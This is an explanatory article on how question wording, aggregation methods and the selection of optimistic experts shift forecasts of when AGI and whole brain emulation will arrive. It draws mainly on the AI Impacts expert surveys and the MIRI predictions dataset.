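# Cognitive and social biases in forecasts of brain emulation and AGI arrival dates

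## What is being forecast and what counts as a bias

Forecasts of machines that match the human mind mostly concern two technologies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Whole brain emulation (WBE) is software that reproduces the function of a particular brain by copying its structure and internal dynamics. Forecasters disagree by decades about when either will arrive. Part of the disagreement may come from biases, which are systematic errors in one direction, such as those caused by wishful thinking or poor intuition about fast growth.

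The dates in three current forecasts span about 46 years. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, the median expert expects AGI in 2050. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 173 forecasters put the first full emulation of a human brain at November 2073 (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016). The three groups were forecasting different events and stated their answers in different forms, so part of that gap has nothing to do with psychology.

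### What would have to exist

AGI has no agreed threshold, and forecasts use different ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a definition that requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Lifland and colleagues set a higher bar for skill, requiring AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, using two other thresholds. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when people could build machines that do every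 occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Surveys can also define the same label differently. In an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, HLMI meant a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than every task. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected this definition and seven others for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They also distinguish three moments that forecasters tend to conflate: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories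 began to adopt it. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Whole brain emulation is a clearer target than AGI. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) describes it as automatically scanning a brain, decoding the relevant circuitry, and generating a program that corresponds one-to-one to the functions of the real brain, with a real or virtual body attached. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal dynamics. It must at least cover nearly all the neurons and follow an accurate map of their connections.

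A simulation therefore does not count as brain emulation just because it is as large as a human brain. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer in 2024. The model was not a copy of a human brain, since the largest piece of one that anyone has mapped down to its synapses (the junctions between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

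Neuromorphic AI is AI whose hardware or design borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. A typical example is a chip whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses and stay idle in between. Such chips already exist, so a useful forecast of when neuromorphic AI will arrive must specify a level of performance, such as AGI. Work towards emulation might well produce brain-inspired AI on the way. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rests on the claim that extracting some capabilities from the brain is much easier than copying all of it. Forecasters on Metaculus seem to agree that the full copy will come late, since they give emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Their 2073 date is for emulation, so it does not imply that they are sceptical about AGI.

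### A date as a summary of probabilities

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and keeps some for the possibility that the event never happens. Most published dates are medians, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, averaged all respondents' curves, and reported the year in which the average crossed 50%.

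Much goes missing when a spread shrinks to one year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens. On the same condition, the experts put a 25% probability on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition. A single forecaster who held these views would give a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a 20% chance of no agreed AGI this century. The point of even odds would then fall around 2057, seven years after the headline date. (The published figures are medians across a panel, so no one expert need hold all of them.)

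The word "predict" is also ambiguous. As AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) explains, one person may predict the year in which human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year in which it seems almost certain. The imaginary forecaster above could name a year in the 2050s to one journalist and decline to name any year this century to another, without changing their mind. AI Impacts' later article *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points instead of one. In its reanalysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

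### Bias, noise and disagreement

Noise is error without a consistent direction. The same person might forecast 2041 on Monday and 2046 on Friday without learning anything in between. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it doesn't remove a shared bias. If a thousand forecasters all lean five years early, their average will be about five years early too.

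An arrival forecast should be judged against the spread of dates that the evidence supported when the forecaster made it. The true arrival date is still unknown, and knowing it would not settle much. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 2040 and gives a 25% chance to dates after 2055. If AGI arrives in 2056, that forecaster may have made no mistake, since outcomes with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. Experts also disagree about which dates the evidence supported, which is a large part of why claims of bias are hard to prove.

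Disagreement among forecasters is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. AI Impacts noted that predictions of human-level AI range over a century or so, so many of them must be far off, although the aggregate may still be informative. The mistaken forecasters need not all err in the same direction. Forecasters may also disagree because they know different things. Staff at an AI company see the next generation of models before outsiders do, and an earlier date from them may reflect that knowledge. Agreement does not rule out bias either, because forecasters can all share the same one.

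*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analysed four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its model separates three ways in which forecasters can improve: reducing bias, reducing noise, or making better use of valid information. Noise reduction played a surprisingly large part. The method relied on forecasts whose outcomes are known, and there are none for AGI or human brain emulation.

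### Taking a stated date apart

A simpler version of the same idea works as bookkeeping for a single date:

*stated date = date the evidence supports + personal bias + effect of the question + difference of definition + noise*

Every term after the first is a number of years, negative if it makes the date earlier. The definition term measures the distance from a reference definition, and two forecasters' dates can be compared only if they share that reference definition.

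Ana and Ben are two invented people who have read the same papers. The evidence in those papers supports a median arrival date of 2045 for AGI under the reference definition. Ana hopes to see AGI soon, answers a question whose format leads people to give early dates, and assumes AGI only has to do desk work. Ben dislikes hype, answers a question whose format leads people to give late dates, and assumes AGI includes robots that can rewire a house.

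| | Ana | Ben | Share of the gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date the evidence supports | 2045 | 2045 | 0 |
| Personal bias | −5 | +3 | 8 |
| Effect of the question | −4 | +4 | 8 |
| Difference of definition | −5 | +7 | 12 |
| Noise | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| **Stated date** | **2030** | **2060** | **30** |

Ana's and Ben's forecasts end up 30 years apart on the same evidence. Twelve of those years involve no error, because the two are forecasting different events. Anyone who saw only the bottom row and attributed the whole gap to Ana's enthusiasm would overstate her bias sixfold.

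Some effects probably stretch a forecast in proportion to its distance, so adding a fixed number of years is only an approximation. Real cases will rarely match the top row either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. One may think that current methods will scale up to AGI, while another thinks that they lack something essential. This difference between theories of progress becomes a bias only if something other than evidence pushes people towards one of them.

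### Finding a bias before the event

The cleanest way to test for bias is to vary the wording of a question at random. A large gap between the answers must then come from the wording and not from differences between the respondents. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the others fixed years and asked for probabilities. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. The evidence cannot support both answers, but the experiment does not show which is closer to what it supports. The researchers write that they do not know whether either version is more accurate, and they weight the two equally. The method is also limited to influences that an experimenter can assign at random, which excludes hope and a career in AI.

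A second approach is to look for answers that contradict each other. The researchers in the same survey placed the automation of all occupations about 70 years later than the automation of all tasks, although an occupation seems to be little more than a bundle of tasks. If respondents understood the questions as the survey's designers did, at least one of these answers is wrong. But Grace and colleagues suggest that some people read the occupations question as one about adoption, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the occupations estimate as one that requires economic deployment. If specialists reviewing the survey can misread the question, hurried respondents can too, and part of the contradiction would then come from different definitions.

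Researchers can also compare groups that ought to differ in bias. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, covers two groups of superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. Using the same definition of AGI, the group that answered in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s, while Samotsvety, a team that answered in 2023, gave about 28% by 2030. Samotsvety's members had studied AI more closely, which should improve their forecast. They were also more inclined from the start to think AI important, which might distort it, and they answered after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers can't tell from this comparison how much each of these differences contributed to the gap between the forecasts.

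It helps to ask superforecasters and AI experts the same question at the same time, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2026. The superforecasters gave a median of 2047, three years earlier than the experts. This is some evidence against the view that experts' enthusiasm for their own field makes their dates too early, though both groups could still share an error.

Finally, one can score shorter-range forecasts whose dates have passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Only this method compares forecasts with what happened, which is its advantage over the others. But hundreds of forecasters surprised by the same burst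 of progress are closer to one observation than to hundreds, and a slower 18 months might have reversed the ranking. 80,000 Hours also warns that skill at near-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

### Why a motive is not an error

People arguing in public often skip these tests and question forecasters' motives instead. They dismiss company leaders' early dates as attempts to attract investors, and academics' late dates as resentment from people who built their careers on other approaches. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) makes the basic objection that everyone is biased all the time. A critic can find a discreditable motive for any opinion, so finding one does little to show whether the opinion is true.

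A forecaster's motive suggests the sign of one term in the breakdown above, but not its size. It has no bearing on what the evidence supports, so someone who is vocal about wanting an early date may still be correct.

The company leaders are a fair test because they have an obvious incentive to exaggerate. Todd found that they erred in the direction you would expect from that incentive, but only slightly. A listener who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. The superforecasters, who had no comparable product to sell, missed by more over the same period, in the opposite direction.

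## How the wording of a question moves the date

The best measurements of how question wording moves arrival dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times. In the 2023 round, changing the form of the answer moved the typical date by about two decades, and replacing "every task" with "every occupation" moved it by almost seven decades.

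### The AI Impacts surveys

The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six and contacted around 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 responded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50, partly so that people with strong views on AI would not dominate the replies.

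AI Impacts published the results of a further round, held in 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle ends "sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates are still moving closer. The 2023 round was larger, and AI Impacts has since reanalysed the raw answers from that round, so readers can trace how each published date came about.

AI Impacts gives most questions to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets it ask more questions without making the survey longer for each person. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL).

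*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the years in which the average of all respondents' curves reached 50% in three of the rounds:

| Round | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical from round to round, so wording does not explain the changes down each column. The HLMI date moved one year closer between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Grace and colleagues found no sign that the wider choice of venues had much effect on opinion. Even the 2023 respondents who were given the wording that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

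The date by which researchers expected machines to do everything moved much closer, but their forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The same survey included 32 tasks that had also appeared in 2022. Their expected dates moved only one year closer on average, and 11 moved further away. People may answer the broad question partly from a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

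Respondents name a year for each of three probabilities under the survey's fixed-probabilities wording, and a probability for each of three years under its fixed-years wording. Either set of answers gives three points on a curve of probability over time, so someone with settled views should produce the same curve under both wordings.

The two groups drew different ones. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts gives the raw median answers about HLMI in 2023:

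| Wording | Nearest point | Middle point | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% within 5 years | 50% within 20 years | 90% within 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

Respondents who named years put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50%, while respondents who named probabilities put it at 30%. The second group reached 50% at 40 years, which moves the date of even odds from 2043 to 2063. Each respondent saw only one form of the question throughout the survey, so no one contradicted themselves.

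The same effect appeared when the question was about the job of retail salesperson, which is much easier to picture than an abstract idea like HLMI. The median respondent who named probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Among those who named years, about 85% put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

The answers about FAOL are less contradictory than they look. Respondents who named years put even odds 70 years away, while those who named probabilities gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. One person could hold both views if they expected the chance to climb from 10% to 50% over the following two decades. It is better to compare the groups at the same probability, such as 10%, which those who named years reached at 40 years and those who named probabilities reached at 50. A straight line between the first group's points (10% at 40 years and 50% at 70) would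 give about 23% at 50 years, a little over twice the second group's figure. The wording still has an effect, but the gap between the 10% dates is proportionally smaller than for HLMI, where those dates are five and ten years away.

It isn't clear why respondents give earlier dates when they are asked to name a year. When the question supplies the years instead, those numbers might act as hints, so that a respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years assumes the researchers expect the event in that range. The FAOL answers count against this. Those respondents saw 10, 20 and 50 years, all sooner than the 70 years the other group named, so hints should have made their dates earlier, but their dates were later. People might instead be reluctant to give a high probability to something dramatic, whatever the year. That would fit both sets of answers, but the survey can't test it.

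Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities wording produced earlier dates than the fixed-years wording in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. A survey that uses only fixed probabilities will therefore tend to report earlier dates than one that uses only fixed years, even if the respondents hold identical views.

Surveys also define the milestone differently, even when they use the same abbreviation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the views of 296 researchers surveyed in 2019, uses HLMI for *human-level* machine intelligence, meaning machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. "Almost all" and "economically relevant" both make the milestone easier to reach, so an earlier date from that survey need not reflect greater optimism. The survey went back to people who had answered in 2016, which gives it an advantage over AI Impacts'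 fresh samples. With the same people in both rounds, a change in the answers cannot come from a change in who replied.

### Every task and every occupation

If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, full automation of labor should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. For any year *t*:

*P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)*

The definition of FAOL is, if anything, the easier one to satisfy, since it only requires that people *could build* the machines.

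The survey answers show the opposite. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 2% chance. The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL was even wider in the two earlier rounds, so it is not peculiar to one sample.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several explanations that would make the answers more sensible. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption. Someone who expected a world war or a long ban on AI research could reasonably give a later date for FAOL.

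In the raw answers, HLMI has a 30% chance within 20 years if science continues, and FAOL has a 2% chance overall. For both to hold, the chance that science continues can be at most 2/30, or about 7%, so researchers would have to think major disruption about 93% likely within two decades. The mean answers, 35% and 12%, are less extreme but still imply a roughly 65% chance of disruption. (These calculations use group figures, not any one person's beliefs.) Few AI researchers are likely to be that pessimistic, so the missing assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

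The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before people gave a date for full automation of labor (FAOL), they estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This was good preparation, because FAOL only arrives once every occupation can be automated. People who were asked about every task didn't get these questions first, and may have just imagined a very capable machine.

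If that is right, the HLMI date is the less considered of the two and may be too early. The survey provides slight evidence for this. Respondents put HLMI 24 years away but the solution of long-standing problems in mathematics 27 years away. Solving such a problem is itself a task, so they do not seem to have taken the "every" in the definition of HLMI literally.

People may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations, but only mental work for tasks. The later date for occupations would then depend on when robots can do jobs such as rewiring a house. The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated give this explanation limited support. Computer and mathematical occupations were mentioned most often (91 times), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), and no manual trade was among the five most common categories. AI researchers apparently expect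 jobs like their own to be among the last automated.

The remaining explanation is that respondents misread the FAOL question as asking about adoption. This is an easy mistake because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers. AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by asking a random half of respondents about single occupations before the HLMI question. If their HLMI date were decades later than the other half's, question order would explain much of the gap.

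Readers of the survey get the definitions wrong too. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but they quote the definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, which sets a lower bar. Under that definition the gap would not be puzzling, because machines might well match typical workers in most professions decades before they outperform every worker in all professions.

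### From thousands of answers to one headline

A survey's result depends on how researchers combine the answers. Averaging the years people name fails because a few enormous answers can dominate the mean. For full automation of labor (FAOL), such answers raised the mean number of years until a 50% chance to about 784,000. Grace and colleagues instead average the probabilities for each year, which no single answer can distort very much because none can exceed 100%.

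The mean and the median still differ widely when opinion is lopsided. For FAOL within 50 years, the mean probability in the raw answers was 25% and the median was 10%. Most respondents thought it very unlikely, and a minority who thought it likely pulled the mean up. The effect reverses for distant dates. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority's are not and hold the mean down, so the averaged FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

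Adamczewski's reanalysis pools the answers about tasks and occupations and takes the median at each year instead of the mean. The point of even odds then falls in 2073, which is 26 years later than the famous HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the FAOL date. He also fitted more flexible curves to the individual answers, which made little difference. The 2023 survey can therefore support any of these dates:

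| Question | Wording | Method | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Fixed probabilities | Median answer | 2043 |
| Every task | Both | Mean of curves | 2047 |
| Every task | Fixed years | Median answer | 2063 |
| Tasks and occupations | Both | Median of curves | 2073 |
| Every occupation | Fixed years | Median answer | After 2073 |
| Every occupation | Fixed probabilities | Median answer | 2093 |
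| Every occupation | Both | Mean of curves | 2116 |

Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so the 2073 date is not a correction of the others. Pooling makes sense if HLMI and FAOL describe the same event. If many respondents took FAOL to mean adoption, 2073 doesn't estimate the date of either event, because it combines answers about two different ones.

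News reports and summaries rarely present the whole range. Adamczewski found evidence that the HLMI figures have been reported far more widely than the FAOL figures, although the original papers gave them equal prominence. A casual reader will have heard that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2047, but probably won't have heard the FAOL date of 2116. This makes experts seem to expect advanced AI sooner than their full set of answers suggests. The omission needn't be dishonest, since a writer may have room for only one number.

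However, the FAOL date warrants caution because its curve is so flat that small changes of opinion move the date a long way. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the curve climbs from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110 (the published date was 2116). That is about half a percentage point a year, so a five-point rise across the curve would make the date roughly ten years earlier. The HLMI curve climbs from 20% to 50% between 2031 and 2047, so the same rise would move its date by less than three years.

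This helps to explain why the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the raw median times to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL in the 2016 survey as 50, 100 and 200 years. In 2023, the medians from respondents who named years were 40, 70 and 100. Measured from the date of each survey, the 50% date moved from 2116 to 2093. That 23-year shift is smaller than either of the earlier swings and close to the 20-year shift in the averaged curve between the same two rounds. The 2164 date from 2022 looks like an outlier, and much of the 48-year fall in 2023 may just be a return from it.

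### A share of people reported as a chance

Sometimes a question is worded well but people misreport the answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel and the source of the 2050 date for AGI. LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with members of the public. In 2025 one of its results circulated as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress.

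The panelists had not given that probability. The question concerned what panelists would later say, so each person was estimating the share of the panel that would look back and choose "rapid" as the best description. A correction restored this meaning. The two quantities can be far apart, as three imaginary panelists show:

- Ines is sure that the panel will split, with 23% choosing "rapid".
- Tom thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will.
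- Mei thinks there is a 46% chance that exactly half the panel will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will.

Ines, Tom and Mei should all answer 23%, but Ines puts the chance that at least half the panel will call progress rapid at zero, Tom at 23% and Mei at 46%. A reader therefore cannot convert the answer into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how each person expects the panel to divide.

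The form of the answer can matter even more when probabilities are tiny. According to AI Impacts, in a 2023 test by the Forecasting Research Institute, people gave estimates of the chance of human extinction that were almost a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found this effect, and points out that even if one did, it would be unclear which answers were more reliable.

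### Different answers to the same words

Wording can explain much of the gap between two surveys' headline dates, but not the usually larger gap between people who answered the same question in the same form. Among respondents who named years for HLMI in 2023, the 15th percentile for a 50% chance was seven years and the 85th was 50 years, a gap of 43 years. The medians from the two forms of the question differed by 20 years. For FAOL, the same percentiles were 20 and 200 years.

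Respondents who gave probabilities were just as divided. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, about one in seven gave 4% or less, and about as many gave 75% or more. Some of this disagreement may still come from definitions, because two people can read the same sentence and imagine different machines. But someone who expects HLMI in seven years and someone who expects it in 50 will still disagree, whatever the question format or averaging method.

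Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

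## Who becomes an expert and whose forecasts are heard

Researchers who answer the same question disagree by decades, so a published date depends heavily on whose answers went into it. People who expect a technology soon are more likely to enter its field, and those with striking forecasts are more likely to publish them. Both effects skew published dates early, even when everyone reasons well and honestly.

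### Optimists enter the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who enter the AI field tend to expect human-level AI earlier than everyone else does, even before they have learned anything there. A person's expected date depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as a hopeful temperament or a view of how technology has developed in the past. Someone who thinks human-level AI is three centuries away has little reason to spend a career on it. The same selection happens again among those who go on to specialise in AGI.

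Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that people's hunches about the arrival of AGI follow a bell curve centred on 2080, with a standard deviation of 20 years, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 2060 and 2100. Suppose also that the most optimistic tenth enter the field and nobody else does. Everyone who enters then expects AGI before about 2054, and their average head start is:

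*head start = σ × φ(z) / p = 20 × 0.1755 / 0.1 ≈ 35 years*

Here σ is the standard deviation, *p* is the share of people who enter, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. The entrants' average date is 2045.

They then study the evidence, which in this example points to 2080. If they give it the same weight as their hunch, they move halfway, to about 2062. About 17.5 years of the head start remain, even though every entrant has updated honestly. If the evidence were stronger, with a typical error of 10 years against 20 for a hunch, the standard rule for combining the two would leave only a fifth of the head start, or seven years.

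Real selection is surely weaker than this, because people also go into AI for the salary or because they like mathematics. If the factors that decide entry had a correlation of only 0.3 with expecting early dates, the initial gap would be about ten years, and about five years would remain after the entrants had moved halfway.

The people who stay out are also a selected group, but selection distorts their views much less. In the example, their average hunch is 2084, only four years too late. AI Impacts likewise reasons that most of any bias should be among the experts, because they are the smaller group. Any such bias matters because experts make most of the predictions. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically.

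### Early dates get published

The second filter is which researchers within the field make their forecasts public. Imagine 100 researchers, 20 of whom expect AGI within ten years. If half of those 20 write publicly about their forecasts but only one in ten of the other 80 do, readers will see ten early forecasts and eight later ones, so a view held by a fifth of the researchers will look like the majority view.

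Editors then choose among the forecasts that reach them. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) appeared under the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". Some experts think so, but "may" and "as soon as" describe the early end of a range. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed that year, expected AGI in 2050, and superintelligence is usually thought to be harder to achieve.

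The forecasts of AI company leaders are heard more than anyone else's. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), leaders of frontier AI companies predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than the experts on the same institute's panel do. The gap could come from selection in who becomes an expert or whose forecasts are heard, from what the leaders know, or from what they want investors to believe.

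Surveying everyone in a field would remove the bias from whose forecasts are heard, but optimists would still be over-represented in the field itself. Comparing public statements with surveys can therefore only measure the bias from whose forecasts are heard. Measuring the bias from who becomes an expert requires comparing people inside the field with people outside it.

### The MIRI dataset

Both comparisons have relied on the same collection of public predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather them, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala categorized them. The original collection had 95 entries. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeat predictions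 by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and some that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. It also added a few missing predictions.

People rarely state a median date in public, so researchers have to infer one from what they said. AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each statement: the earliest year in which it implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and the latest year in which it implied that human-level AI was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" gives 2050 as the latest year and no earliest year.

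This method can make people look more cautious than they are. It records someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as predicting 3000, even if they privately expect it in 2040. The recorded date is therefore an upper limit on the speaker's median, the date by which they give AI even odds of arriving. Armstrong and Sotala had instead converted each statement into a single median. According to AI Impacts, their method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. The overall median was 2030 by Armstrong and Sotala's method and 2037 by AI Impacts' first measure.

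For predictions made since 2000, that first measure gives these medians:

| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The first filter would produce roughly this order. AGI researchers predict dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers, who predict dates 50 years earlier than people outside the field. But there are only 41 predictions, and AI Impacts calls the smaller groups noisy. The median of six dates is the midpoint between the third and the fourth, so a single new entry could move it by decades. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers made their predictions in earlier years. Someone who said "in 25 years" in 2003 named an earlier date than someone who said it in 2013, but was no more optimistic.

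### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* reported from the same data that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and for a while this seemed correct. If that were true, AI researchers would seem to have no useful extra knowledge about timing. It would also count against the first filter, which should make experts' dates earlier.

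AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the result to a spreadsheet. The public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert, but it did categorize how each person had reached their prediction, with labels such as "outside view", "causal model" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. It applied to 62 entries and not to the other 33, exactly matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala thought the label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was an error.

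The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared at least once in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for the forecast. Such overlaps made up only a little over 10% of the data. The larger problem was that both groups mixed experts with non-experts.

Armstrong then compared the actual groups. Of the AGI researchers' predictions, 54% put AI 10 to 25 years away and 8% put it more than 75 years away. For people outside AI and futurism, the figures were 13% and 50%. The difference is large, but the percentages suggest only 13 predictions in the first group and about eight in the second. Even so, the 2012 result can no longer be used as evidence that experts and non-experts think alike.

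### Statements against surveys

If people who expect early arrival are more likely to speak up, the dates in public statements should be earlier than those in surveys of similar people, because surveys also include people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts made seven such comparisons. Where a survey mixed two groups, the table gives the range between the two groups' medians.

| Survey | Respondents | Median in statements | Median in survey | Difference (years) |
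|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers, others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| Klein | Futurists, others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers, others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | In range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concludes that surveys give dates about a decade later than statements do, and calls this a ballpark estimate. The evidence may not support even a ballpark estimate. The largest difference, from the Bainbridge survey, depends on a median of 2062 for statements by people outside the field, but the group medians above give 2101. Using 2101 would make the survey's date 16 years *earlier* than the statements. AI Impacts also counted the Kruel interviews as both surveys and statements, so they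 are partly compared with themselves.

Other flaws make the effect look smaller than it is. Each date taken from a statement is the latest the speaker could have meant, so the true gap may be wider. The 2056 date for AI@50, a conference held in 2006, also looks too early. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports some of the votes taken there. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never", so the median answer was some unknown date after 2056. A gap of around a decade between statements and surveys is plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

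### Selection or knowledge

People who enter a field also learn things that outsiders don't know. AGI researchers may have given early dates because they saw signs of progress that others had missed. AI Impacts accepts that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation, and recent progress has made it more credible. Compared with a forecast like Lifland and colleagues', which gives a substantial chance of arrival before 2028, the AGI researchers' 2033 looks unremarkable and the outsiders' 2101 looks far too late. But fast progress makes all optimistic forecasts look better, including those made without special knowledge.

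AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups' predictions as an upper limit on selection bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. But AI Impacts then uses this upper limit as an estimate when it concludes that predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades". If differences in knowledge account for half of a gap, selection can account for at most the other half. Sarma and colleagues also list the selection of optimists as a limitation of expert surveys, but they cite AI Impacts for it, so their review adds no separate evidence.

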